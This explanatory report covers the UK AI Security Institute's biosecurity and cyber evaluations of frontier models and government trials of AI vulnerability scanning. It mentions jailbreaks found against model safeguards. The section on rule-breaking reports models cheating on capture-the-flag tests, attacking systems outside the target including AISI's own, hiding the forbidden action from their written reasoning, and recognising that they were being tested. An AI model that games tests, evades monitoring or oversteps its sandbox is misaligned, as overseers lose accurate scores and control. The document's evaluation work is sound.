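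The person also has to get dangerous answers out of the model, which has become harder with some systems. In AISI's tests of two models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to get biological misuse answers from the earlier one and more than seven hours to get them from the later one. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of weaknesses. Finding these weaknesses takes skill in attacking AI systems, for which open expertise is enough.

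Dstl's knowledge is useful for judging whether a model's dangerous answers are correct. In its 2024 tests, AISI counted how often models complied with a private set of harmful questions, but it did not mark the answers for accuracy because the questions had no "reportable correct answers". Instead, it used harmless questions on similar subjects to check whether breaking the safeguards made a model's answers worse. This was a sensible substitute, but it did not show whether the harmful answers were accurate. A defence scientist who knew the correct answers might find that an alarming reply was nonsense or that a vague one contained an important detail.

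Laws, suppliers' rules and the published work of biosecurity specialists show which materials are hard to obtain and why. A civilian expert can usually use these open sources to tell whether a model's advice on obtaining materials would make much difference. Secret information would change that judgement if officials knew of a weakness in the controls, or knew that a particular group already had what it needed. The police and the intelligence agencies are more likely than Dstl to know that.

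**Hands-on skill.** Researchers disagree most about this step, and they can study it openly because work with harmless organisms requires many of the same techniques. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, or four people and five if the groups were about equal in size. The trial is good evidence that the models of the time did not turn novices into competent virologists. But with so few successes, it could easily have missed a smaller effect, and it cannot show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

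The result is hard to reconcile with AISI's remark that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. The tasks may have been different, and AISI did not say how often its novices succeeded. A model could also help people with single tasks without getting them through a long sequence, where one failure is enough to stop them.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, still counts a lack of practical skill as a significant barrier for non-experts. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments overstate this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed for a bomb, and argue that a language model can put much of what such a project requires into words. Their example shows that a determined amateur can succeed, but it doesn't show how many others tried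 and failed, and it involved an explosive rather than a virus. Dstl could help if it knew how often real attempts had failed for lack of skill. A large open trial with current models would be more useful than any classified record for answering the general question of whether AI improves people's laboratory work.

Producing a large amount of a substance or organism reliably is harder than producing a little in a laboratory. Industry does this with medicines, enzymes and chemicals, and much of the knowledge is public. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has used the mass production of a harmless bacterium as one of its protocol tasks, but it is difficult to show that a harmless organism is a fair stand-in for a dangerous one. AISI has acknowledged that it must validate such substitutes with "clear evidence" and the help of experts in the field. Hardly anyone outside a defence laboratory has handled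 both the substitute and the real agent, so Dstl's advice could change the conclusion drawn from a test. A feasible protocol for the substitute means little if the real agent is much harder to produce, and the test understates the danger if the real agent is easier.

Restricted knowledge probably matters most at the delivery step. AISI has published no results on delivery, but it says that it withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, so it may well test this in private. A defence laboratory has to understand how an agent behaves outside a flask to design detectors and protective equipment. A university biologist could misjudge, in either direction, whether a plan would work. The open literature is a poor guide, partly because scientists who know have good reasons not to publish.

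The answer also depends on who is using the model. AISI's public uplift results cover non-experts and novices, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that people with some university training in biology may gain more, since they ask more precise questions and can spot bad answers. A model that doesn't help a novice could still save a trained person months of work. Intelligence officers would have to judge whether any trained people are trying to make such a weapon, because no laboratory test can show that.

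Private organisations can do part of this work. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security settings, to write the questions for its 2024 test, which covered every stage through to release. RAND (2024) had teams plan biological attacks with and without AI help, and stressed that it used no classified information and required no security clearances. Testers can therefore ask about the later stages without Dstl, but without the state's help they have to judge the answers by what is publicly known, which is least reliable for scale and delivery.

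### Who decides that a model is dangerous

AISI measures what models can do, but other parts of government decide how much ability is too much. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government had set a threshold of dangerous capability that would trigger action, including for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Narayan replied that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence manage those risks between them, including "defining thresholds for harm" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). His own department did not set thresholds in other departments' areas. He did not say whether a threshold existed.

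The Ministry of Defence has few sources of scientific advice on such a threshold other than Dstl, so Dstl may have most influence here. If so, its scientists could decide what a score means without having seen the test. In July 2026 AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, one of the four departments Narayan had listed, which may have brought the people who run the tests closer to the people who interpret them. The only thresholds the Trends Report mentions are the AI companies' own, and AISI also assesses the companies' models against these.

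AISI's technical posts from 2024 give some idea of how it works with government specialists. In May AISI said it was partnering with "government experts" on chemistry and biology to "directly assess the most national-security-relevant dangerous capabilities of models". In September Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen wrote that AISI expected to refine its risk models with advice from government experts and to send its results back to them. They also recommended agreeing the details of the human baseline with the people who would use the results, so that everyone knew beforehand whether a model beating it would be a cause for concern. Some of these experts may well have come from Dstl, but the UK Health Security Agency and the Home Office also employ people who fit the description. The posts came out before ministers announced the partnership with Dstl, so if its scientists were already involved, the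 arrangement was at least several months old when it was announced.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists its contributors without their employers, so a Dstl scientist on loan could be among them. The list includes Pencharz, Sandbrink and Jorgensen, who helped to write AISI's accounts of its methods, so AISI's own staff probably designed a good part of the tests, with outside specialists supplying questions and marking schemes.

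### The gap in the research agenda

In its research agenda of May 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) named dual-use science as one of its six priority areas. It defined the area in one sentence and stated in a footnote that the agenda would not cover the details of this work. Cyber misuse has a full section, which includes the methods, the number of automated tests (more than 80) and a list of future projects. AISI did not explain the footnote, saying only that the sensitivity of its work prevented it from publishing all its methods and aims.

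Publishing research on biology calls for more care than publishing research on cyber security. When researchers publish a software flaw, the people who run the software can usually fix it, but the human body can't be fixed in the same way. A research plan also reveals its writers' priorities. If AISI announced that it was about to study one particular step in making a weapon, readers could infer that officials thought AI might help with that step. The inference would be stronger if they knew that Dstl had supplied the threat information behind the plan.

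These reasons justify withholding the questions, the risk models and the list of steps that worry officials most. They do not explain why AISI left out the kinds of test it runs, since it had already described its question sets and protocol tasks in public, and it later published scores from both, seven months after the agenda. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding flaws in tests they do not know about. Pencharz and his colleagues, by contrast, published their method to get criticism from other researchers, and it did have a flaw, because the automatic marker passed answers that experts then failed.

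The case for keeping secret who does the work is weaker still. AISI could say that Dstl scientists had reviewed its marking schemes, or had checked that its harmless substitutes were realistic, without naming any agent or technique. Readers would know that someone with relevant experience had examined how AISI gets from a test score to a judgement about risk.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. Employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine piece of genetic engineering on a common bacterium, some with the help of an AI model and others with only the internet. The study suggests that Dstl could run and publish similar work without revealing anything it knows about weapons.

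## Cyber tests: what is published and what the NCSC and GCHQ add

AISI publishes far more about its cyber tests than about its chemical and biological ones. It credits the NCSC with helping to decide which attacks to worry about and advising on the design of AISI's newest and hardest test. AISI does not mention the rest of GCHQ in connection with any published cyber result.

### From a risk scenario to a test

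A cyber evaluation starts with a risk scenario, an account of how AI could contribute to a seriously harmful attack. The AI Security Institute said in its research agenda that it identifies these scenarios with the NCSC and LASR, and gave attacks on critical national infrastructure and the growth of profitable cyber crime as examples. Its staff then work out which abilities a model would need for each scenario, and how expert a person would have to be to get that help from the model. They build tests for those abilities and a framework for judging risk from the scores.

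The agencies' knowledge could make a large difference at the first step. For example, if the NCSC knew that gangs attacking hospitals usually get in but then find nothing valuable, AISI would learn more from testing whether a model can navigate a network than whether it can break in. AISI has not published its list of scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell how much the NCSC changed it. The credit to LASR is even less specific, since GCHQ, Dstl and AISI itself all belong to it.

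### Narrow tasks and expert probing

AISI's quickest tests are narrow tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. By spring 2026, AISI was using 95 of them, at four levels of difficulty. They cover skills such as cryptography, finding software flaws, and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code).

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates on the expert-level tasks in spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, against 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the top two is probably too small to mean much, but both were far ahead of the other two models. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one company.

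AISI calls its cyber version of expert red teaming "expert probing". Teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model to find out how little human help it needs to finish a task, and how far they can push its capabilities. An analyst who knew how a particular state's hackers work could imitate them in such a session, but AISI has not said whether anyone from the NCSC or GCHQ has joined one.

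AISI's research agenda also included plans for uplift studies, which would measure how much a model helps less skilled people with cyber tasks. No such study appears in AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026. Its main published results are about what a model can do by itself, so they don't show how much a model would help a less skilled attacker.

### How AISI calculates a doubling time

AISI also uses the narrow tasks to measure how fast models are improving. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked for estimates on the rest. It then uses a model's success rates across the suite to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example,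 a time horizon of 16 minutes.

The doubling time is the number of months it takes for the time horizon of the best models to double. If the horizon grows from H₁ to H₂ in m months, it has doubled log₂(H₂/H₁) times, and the doubling time is m divided by that number. Suppose the best model one January has a horizon of 16 minutes, and the best model a year later has a horizon of 128 minutes. The horizon has grown eightfold, which is three doublings, so the doubling time is 12 ÷ 3 = 4 months.

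In practice, AISI uses more than two models. It takes those that were the most capable of their time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

horizon after t months = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start and D is the doubling time. The estimate is the value of D that brings the curve closest to the measured points.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Over a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

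The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time, so it does not depend on any single model. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using results from METR, a research non-profit. The February estimate is affected by AISI's decision to allow each model only 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. AISI set this limit because without it the best models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. In separate work, AISI found that raising such limits changes how fast the models appear to be improving.

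AISI is also running out of hard tasks. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth when AISI lifted the token limit. These results therefore set only a minimum for the two models' abilities. The same models still failed about three in ten expert-level tasks. This fits AISI's warning that models struggle with some tasks humans do quickly and easily complete others that humans find hard.

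### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI adapted its first cyber tests from public capture-the-flag puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore designed its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack, planning many steps and recovering when one fails. It based the ranges on what its risk modelling required, so the NCSC's advice on scenarios may have influenced them indirectly.

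AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, which runs machinery. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, and the designers have left a route for it to find. The designers left no such route in Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI first reported on in December 2026.

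| Range | Model | Successful attempts | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None | April 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
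| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

Small differences in the table mean little. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will often succeed twice in one set of ten attempts and three times in the next. Even Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six could be partly luck. It is more telling that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted, and that within about a month a newer version had also completed Cooling Tower.

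AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards separately. Digital Watch reported that AISI's specialists found a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

### Kimi K3 and the open-weight models

AISI also measures how far other models trail the leading American ones. In July 2026 it published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It carried out the assessment with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to AISI, they found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed US models, which people can use only through their developers' services, on cyber ability.

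In a study from the same month, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI compared the models on 70 narrow tasks and on The Last Ones, and the open models were further behind on The Last Ones. AISI cautioned that the result does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

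This gap is more worrying given what the NCSC knows about real attackers. In November 2026 it reported that criminals were combining attack software with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If attackers use open models, those models' scores are a better guide to the attacks companies face now, while the scores of the best closed models indicate what may follow some months later.

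### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built a series of harder ranges "in consultation with" the NCSC, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The designers considered how attackers might approach the network, had experts review its security design, and added automated security controls. AISI wanted to see whether models could discover an attack path that nobody had planted, according to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

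AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled and no internet access. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it used a version that OpenAI had not yet released and ran the tests between 10 and 13 November, a few days before the company published the model's system card. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, although AISI thought more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped it, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) noted.

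Most headlines reported GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50 in computing. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the model's median as 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even at the median, $168 would buy very little of a human expert's time.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that the model does well on this network. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, it would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But every run used the same network, and AISI would learn almost nothing about how the model does on a different network by running the test 12 more times on this one.

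A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though still no login details, so AISI interprets the results as if the attacker already had a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that these models can move through a well-secured network, but weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test attacks that start from a foothold and attacks that start from outside separately. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search.

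Irregular, a security testing company that has also worked with AISI, reached a more cautious conclusion about the older of the two successful models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that this did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two results do not necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, the setup mistake made AISI's range easier, and the two organisations may have given the model different amounts of time.

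AISI said its results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber security, the top level of the company's scale. It was particularly struck that the models succeeded by forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in its ranges before. It described the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

### Models that break the rules

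A model can also get a high score by cheating. In July 2026 AISI published a study of five models on capture-the-flag tasks that each had clear rules and an intended route to the solution. All five sometimes broke the rules, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Common methods were searching the internet for the solution, probing the test software for answers and attacking systems outside the target.

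AISI used another AI model to detect the cheating, and it treats the rates as minimums because that model may have missed some cases. Asking the tested models afterwards was unreliable, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was not much more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no visible reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases.

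By a rough calculation, cheating could have raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by at most 11.4 points, which would make its true rate at least 60%. This assumes that AISI counted every cheating run as an honest pass and that models cheat as often on expert-level tasks as on the others. An error that large could easily change the order of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which were less than three points apart, but GPT-5.5 would still be ahead of GPT-5.4, at 52.4%. The actual error is probably smaller, because not every attempt to cheat succeeds and AISI can discard the runs it catches, but it could be larger if models cheat more on hard tasks.

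Cheating makes a score less accurate, but it can also reveal a dangerous ability. Real attackers have no rules to follow, so a model that attacks the computer running the test has shown some hacking skill, though not the skill the testers meant to measure. In one case in the study, staff accidentally set a model an impossible task, and it used a service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own test systems. The attempt triggered a security alert, and AISI said it might have worked against weaker systems. A more serious failure in July 2026, when agents under test acted against real organisations, began in the same kind of permissive test. Turning off the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy, stops a model from looking up the answers.

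Models may also detect that they are being tested. In the spring of 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. A model that has identified its tester might behave differently from one used by a criminal, and a more realistic cyber range would make it harder for the model to distinguish a test from real use.

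### The missing defenders

The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy had no security staff to watch for intruders and lock them out, as a well-run company would. The first two also lacked ordinary defensive tools and did not penalise models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside. It said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported. Zero Energy's automated controls provided some of the missing defence, but the range cannot show whether a model would stay hidden from a team looking for it.

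*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents attacked simulated networks, some with AI defenders and some without. Attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended networks, depending on the scenario, and 0% to 55% of the time against active defenders. The agents and networks were different from AISI's, so these figures cannot be used to correct AISI's results, but they suggest that a perfect score on an undefended range could fall a long way if the range had active defenders.

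SpecterOps, the private security firm that helped to build AISI's ranges, knows how companies defend their networks, so it can make the ranges more realistic without secret information. The agencies may be able to add details about the most capable attackers, such as which tools a hostile state uses, how long its hackers will wait inside a network, and which parts of the national infrastructure they have already tried to enter. GCHQ probably also knows a good deal from its own work on cyber attack about how to avoid being noticed by a competent defender, a skill that AISI's ranges have not yet tested.

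Using such knowledge directly in a test would be risky. If AISI built a range around a software flaw known only to GCHQ, and the model ran on its developer's computers, the developer could learn of the flaw. It is safer to use secret knowledge to decide in general terms what a range should contain, or to judge afterwards whether a result matters.

Some of the most useful corrections are public anyway. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but added that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no ability that typical attackers lacked. This implies that The Last Ones, with its weak defences and planted route, may be a better guide than Zero Energy to the danger most organisations face today. Zero Energy is more relevant to attacks by a determined state, or by criminals a year from now.

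The NCSC's evidence also shows a delay between high test scores and a rise in attacks, which AISI could not have learned about from a range, however realistic. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September nobody had seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes companies had issued over the summer. The NCSC reported its marked rise two months later.

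### What the record says about the NCSC and the rest of GCHQ

The Zero Energy range is the best public evidence that one of the agencies has worked on an AISI test. According to the technical report, as cited by Constantin, SpecterOps and AISI built the range and the NCSC reviewed its design. Previously, the NCSC's role in reviewing tests had to be inferred from its help with risk scenarios. Its review of Zero Energy was probably at least part of the security design review that AISI mentions in its summary of the report.

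Reviewing a design is still a limited job, because a reviewer can point out that a network is unrealistic or badly defended without seeing a model or a result. The setup mistake in Zero Energy also suggests that the NCSC did not check the finished range in detail, or at least that nobody who checked it noticed the problem. It is not clear what the reviewers asked AISI to change.

Author lists and acknowledgements add little. AISI credits the Zero Energy report to its "Cyber and Autonomous Systems team" without naming individuals, so an NCSC official on loan to the team could have been involved. In a testimonial in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanked the firm for "designing and building" the earlier ranges used in its study of multi-step attacks. There is no comparable evidence that the NCSC helped with those ranges, or that it contributed anything to the narrow tasks beyond the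 scenarios behind them. AISI lists only CAISI as its partner in the assessment of Kimi K3.

The NCSC is much more visible after a test than before it. AISI says it tracks the pace of progress to help governments prepare, then works with bodies such as the NCSC that advise businesses. In June 2026 the science department and the NCSC cited AISI's evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in *When AI Leaves the Lab* as evidence that models were improving quickly at cyber tasks. They also warned that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding, and gave this as their reason for trying the models on government systems.

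The NCSC responded fastest to Zero Energy. On 1 December, the day AISI announced the results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and told organisations to reassess their risk. To respond the same day, the NCSC must have seen the results before the public did. It evidently found them convincing enough to act on, despite the setup mistake and the lack of defenders.

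There is no comparable published evidence that the rest of GCHQ takes part. Adam Beaumont, who was returning to GCHQ, was still AISI's interim director when it published its results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but his position does not show that GCHQ took part in the tests. GCHQ also belongs to the Five Eyes alliance, which warned in June 2026 that frontier AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months. The agencies could have based that warning on AISI's results, on their own intelligence or on both.

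GCHQ's intelligence staff could also have contributed through the NCSC. If they told an NCSC reviewer how a hostile state's hackers behave, and the reviewer used this to suggest a change to Zero Energy, AISI would have had no reason to credit anyone but the NCSC.

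## Trials on live government networks

A model that can break into AISI's ranges, which imitate real networks, might still be of little use to someone protecting a government department. In 2026 the government ran two pilots in which its own staff used frontier models to look for weaknesses in government software. The science department and the NCSC published a case study of the first pilot, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, on 12 June. The models in that pilot read published source code and did not move around live networks, although the Cabinet Office later wrote of vulnerabilities "across government systems".

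### How the first pilot worked

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the science department, led the first pilot. For a month, teams from nine government organisations met weekly for hackathons to build and try out software. GC3 gave the teams access to AI models and let them make their own tools. Each week, they built on what had worked best the week before. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with them.

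GC3 chose public code partly for convenience. The UK government encourages departments to publish new source code unless they have a specific reason not to, and departments check the code closely before publishing it. Officials could therefore send it to AI companies with little further review. But anyone else could have scanned the same code with the same kind of model, so the teams were trying to find flaws before an attacker did.

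The case study does not list the models the teams used. It mentions Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 only as examples of recent progress. One department wrote "Claude Skills", reusable sets of instructions for Anthropic's model, so it presumably used some version of Claude.

The teams worked in different ways. One passed each repository (a project's code store) through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the work of the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed, and dealt with the false alarms. Another team started with conventional scanning programs and gave the results to the models as leads. The models read the code, worked out whether several small flaws could combine to allow an attack, and confirmed which findings were viable. The department that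 wrote the Claude Skills based them on an earlier audit of hundreds of its services, so that different people could check every repository in the same way.

### What the teams found and what went wrong

The teams reported 407 findings. The most serious would have let an attacker get past a login, see private data or run programs on someone else's computer. The departments fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

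The case study describes in detail one critical flaw, found in a GitHub repository for a major government digital service. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, can run automatic jobs when something happens in a repository, such as installing a new version of a program. Outsiders can propose changes to public code, and GitHub limits which jobs their proposals can start. In this repository, a stranger could start a chain of jobs by posting a specially worded comment under an open proposal. The limits did not apply because the comment, rather than the proposal, started the jobs. One job then copied text from the comment into its own settings and executed it. An attacker could have used this to run commands on the machine doing the job, steal the passwords and access tokens stored there, and perhaps take control of the repository.

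Each part of that chain may look harmless to a program that checks one file at a time. According to the case study, the models could also trace a weakness from one service into another, which traditional scanners cannot do.

GC3 described the failures as lessons and gave no figures for them. The agents produced suspected flaws far faster than people could check them. Badly planned runs spent money on unimportant code, and when a team filtered the results poorly, security staff who were already stretched had to do the extra work. Confirmed flaws then went into the departments' ordinary repair queue. The case study gives no false alarm rate or record of the hours people spent checking, so other organisations can't tell from it whether the method would save them work.

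The only published cost of the first pilot is £13,000 for tokens, or about £32 per finding. That is cheap, but it excludes staff time. If a specialist spent one hour checking each finding, at a cost of £50 an hour, the checking would cost about £20,000, more than the tokens. The true cost of checking would be higher, because people also had to examine suspected flaws that turned out not to be real.

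In June, Paul Chichester, then the NCSC's director of operations, said the government was using the models to find weaknesses that "would have taken weeks or months to find", as quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. He is well placed to judge, but nobody has published a comparison with human specialists searching the same code without AI.

### What the figure of over 1,000 vulnerabilities counts

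The larger figure comes from October. Narayan (2026) gave combined results for both pilots in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, and credited them to the Government Cyber Unit, the central team that coordinates cyber security across government.

| | First pilot (June) | Both pilots (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 government organisations | 18 departments |
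| Repositories | Not published | 548 |
| Result | 407 "findings" | 1,352 "vulnerabilities" |
| Cost of tokens | £13,000 | Not published |

If the October total includes everything from the first pilot, the second added 945. Much less is public about the second pilot. GC3 had planned to include more departments, more models and private government code, but Narayan did not say how many of the 548 repositories were private.

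The total works out at about two and a half vulnerabilities per repository. Narayan told Parliament that the pilots had used AI "to find and address" all 1,352. In its press release the same day, the Cabinet Office said that the pilots had "identified and addressed" over 1,000 vulnerabilities, but further down it called them "potential" ones. According to the case study, some of the 407 findings were flaws that departments already understood and had guarded against in another way, and departments prioritised patching the critical and high-risk ones that they thought an attacker could exploit. "Addressed" may therefore include flaws that staff reviewed and decided needed no repair. The critical flaws are the only group that officials have clearly said departments fixed in full.

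The figure also doesn't show how serious the flaws were on average, and a thousand minor ones might matter less than the single flaw on GitHub. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, noted that the government had not broken the total down by severity or department.

The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) presented the October figure, rounded down, as a revelation on 1 December. Chapman reported that the press had also highlighted a flaw that could have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed digital service. This is probably the GitHub flaw that the government had described in June. If so, the code would have run on the machine that handled the automatic jobs, and an attacker would have needed further steps to reach the service.

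A separate government scanning service covers about 6,000 organisations and leads to about 400 confirmed vulnerabilities being resolved each month, according to The Record. The first pilot produced about as many findings in a month from only nine organisations. This suggests that the models found a lot that routine scanning had missed, but the comparison is loose because the service's figure includes only confirmed vulnerabilities that have been resolved, while the pilot's includes findings of every kind.

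No one knows how many flaws the models missed, either. In November an outside researcher found more than 100 serious flaws in UK government code (Lojo, 2026, *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code*). If the pilots had already scanned that code, the models or the people checking their results overlooked many serious flaws, but if they had not, the findings mainly show how much code was left to scan.

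### Defensive work beyond source code

In March 2026, before the results of the pilots came out, AISI and the NCSC had set out wider ambitions in a joint article on the NCSC's website. The article advised organisations on how to prepare. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a short notice about the article, lists three ways defenders could use AI: to make systems harder to break into, to detect and investigate threats, and to automate the response to an attack.

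The pilots mainly tried the first of these uses. Narayan said they had also helped organisations detect "advanced cyber threats", which would be an example of the second. He did not say what the threats were, how many were found or what part AI played. Detection normally means examining records of activity on working systems, so this may be the only part of the pilots that involved live networks.

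The third use is still largely a plan. In July the government announced that the NCSC and the science department would build the AI system behind Cyber Shield, the national defence programme. Asokan (2026) reported in *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* that it would look for weaknesses in old systems and coordinate repairs nationally.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also run a small trial on one of its own working systems. It used frontier models and coding agents to look for mistakes in its cloud computing setup, and found some. The two methods that took the most human effort gave the clearest and most useful results. In one, staff used Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, to build an automated test that probed the system. In the other, a person worked alongside the model as it attacked. AISI said the exercise had made its research systems materially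 more secure.

On 12 October, alongside other measures on AI risk, Narayan announced an "urgent extension" of the work on government systems, with attention to those at highest risk. Chapman said the new funding was £24 million, more than 1,800 times what the first pilot spent on tokens. Although the programme will be larger and last longer, most of the money will probably go on people, tools and fixing the problems the models find, rather than on tokens.

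Private code is harder to work with than public code because a department that sends it to an AI company shows an outsider how an important system works, and possibly where it is weak. The government has not explained what protections it uses when sharing private code.

### How a trial compares with a simulated test

A model that breaks into a cyber range after fifty failed attempts has still succeeded, and the failures use only time and tokens. But a defender who receives fifty false alarms has to investigate them all. The same model could therefore be a dangerous attacker and still create a lot of unnecessary work for defenders, which AISI's scores would not show. The pilots were a better test of whether a department could cope with what the models produced.

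The teams also faced conditions that are difficult to build into a range, such as an old safeguard that makes a flaw harmless. The Last Ones range had a planted route for the model to find, whereas in real code the model has to identify which of many imperfections matter. Sometimes only the people who run the service know which ones do.

AISI knows what counts as success on its ranges and can run the same test many times with different models, whereas the pilots had no list of the flaws in the code to check the models' findings against. GC3 did not report planting known flaws or asking human experts to search a sample of the code separately, either of which would have let it estimate how many flaws the models missed.

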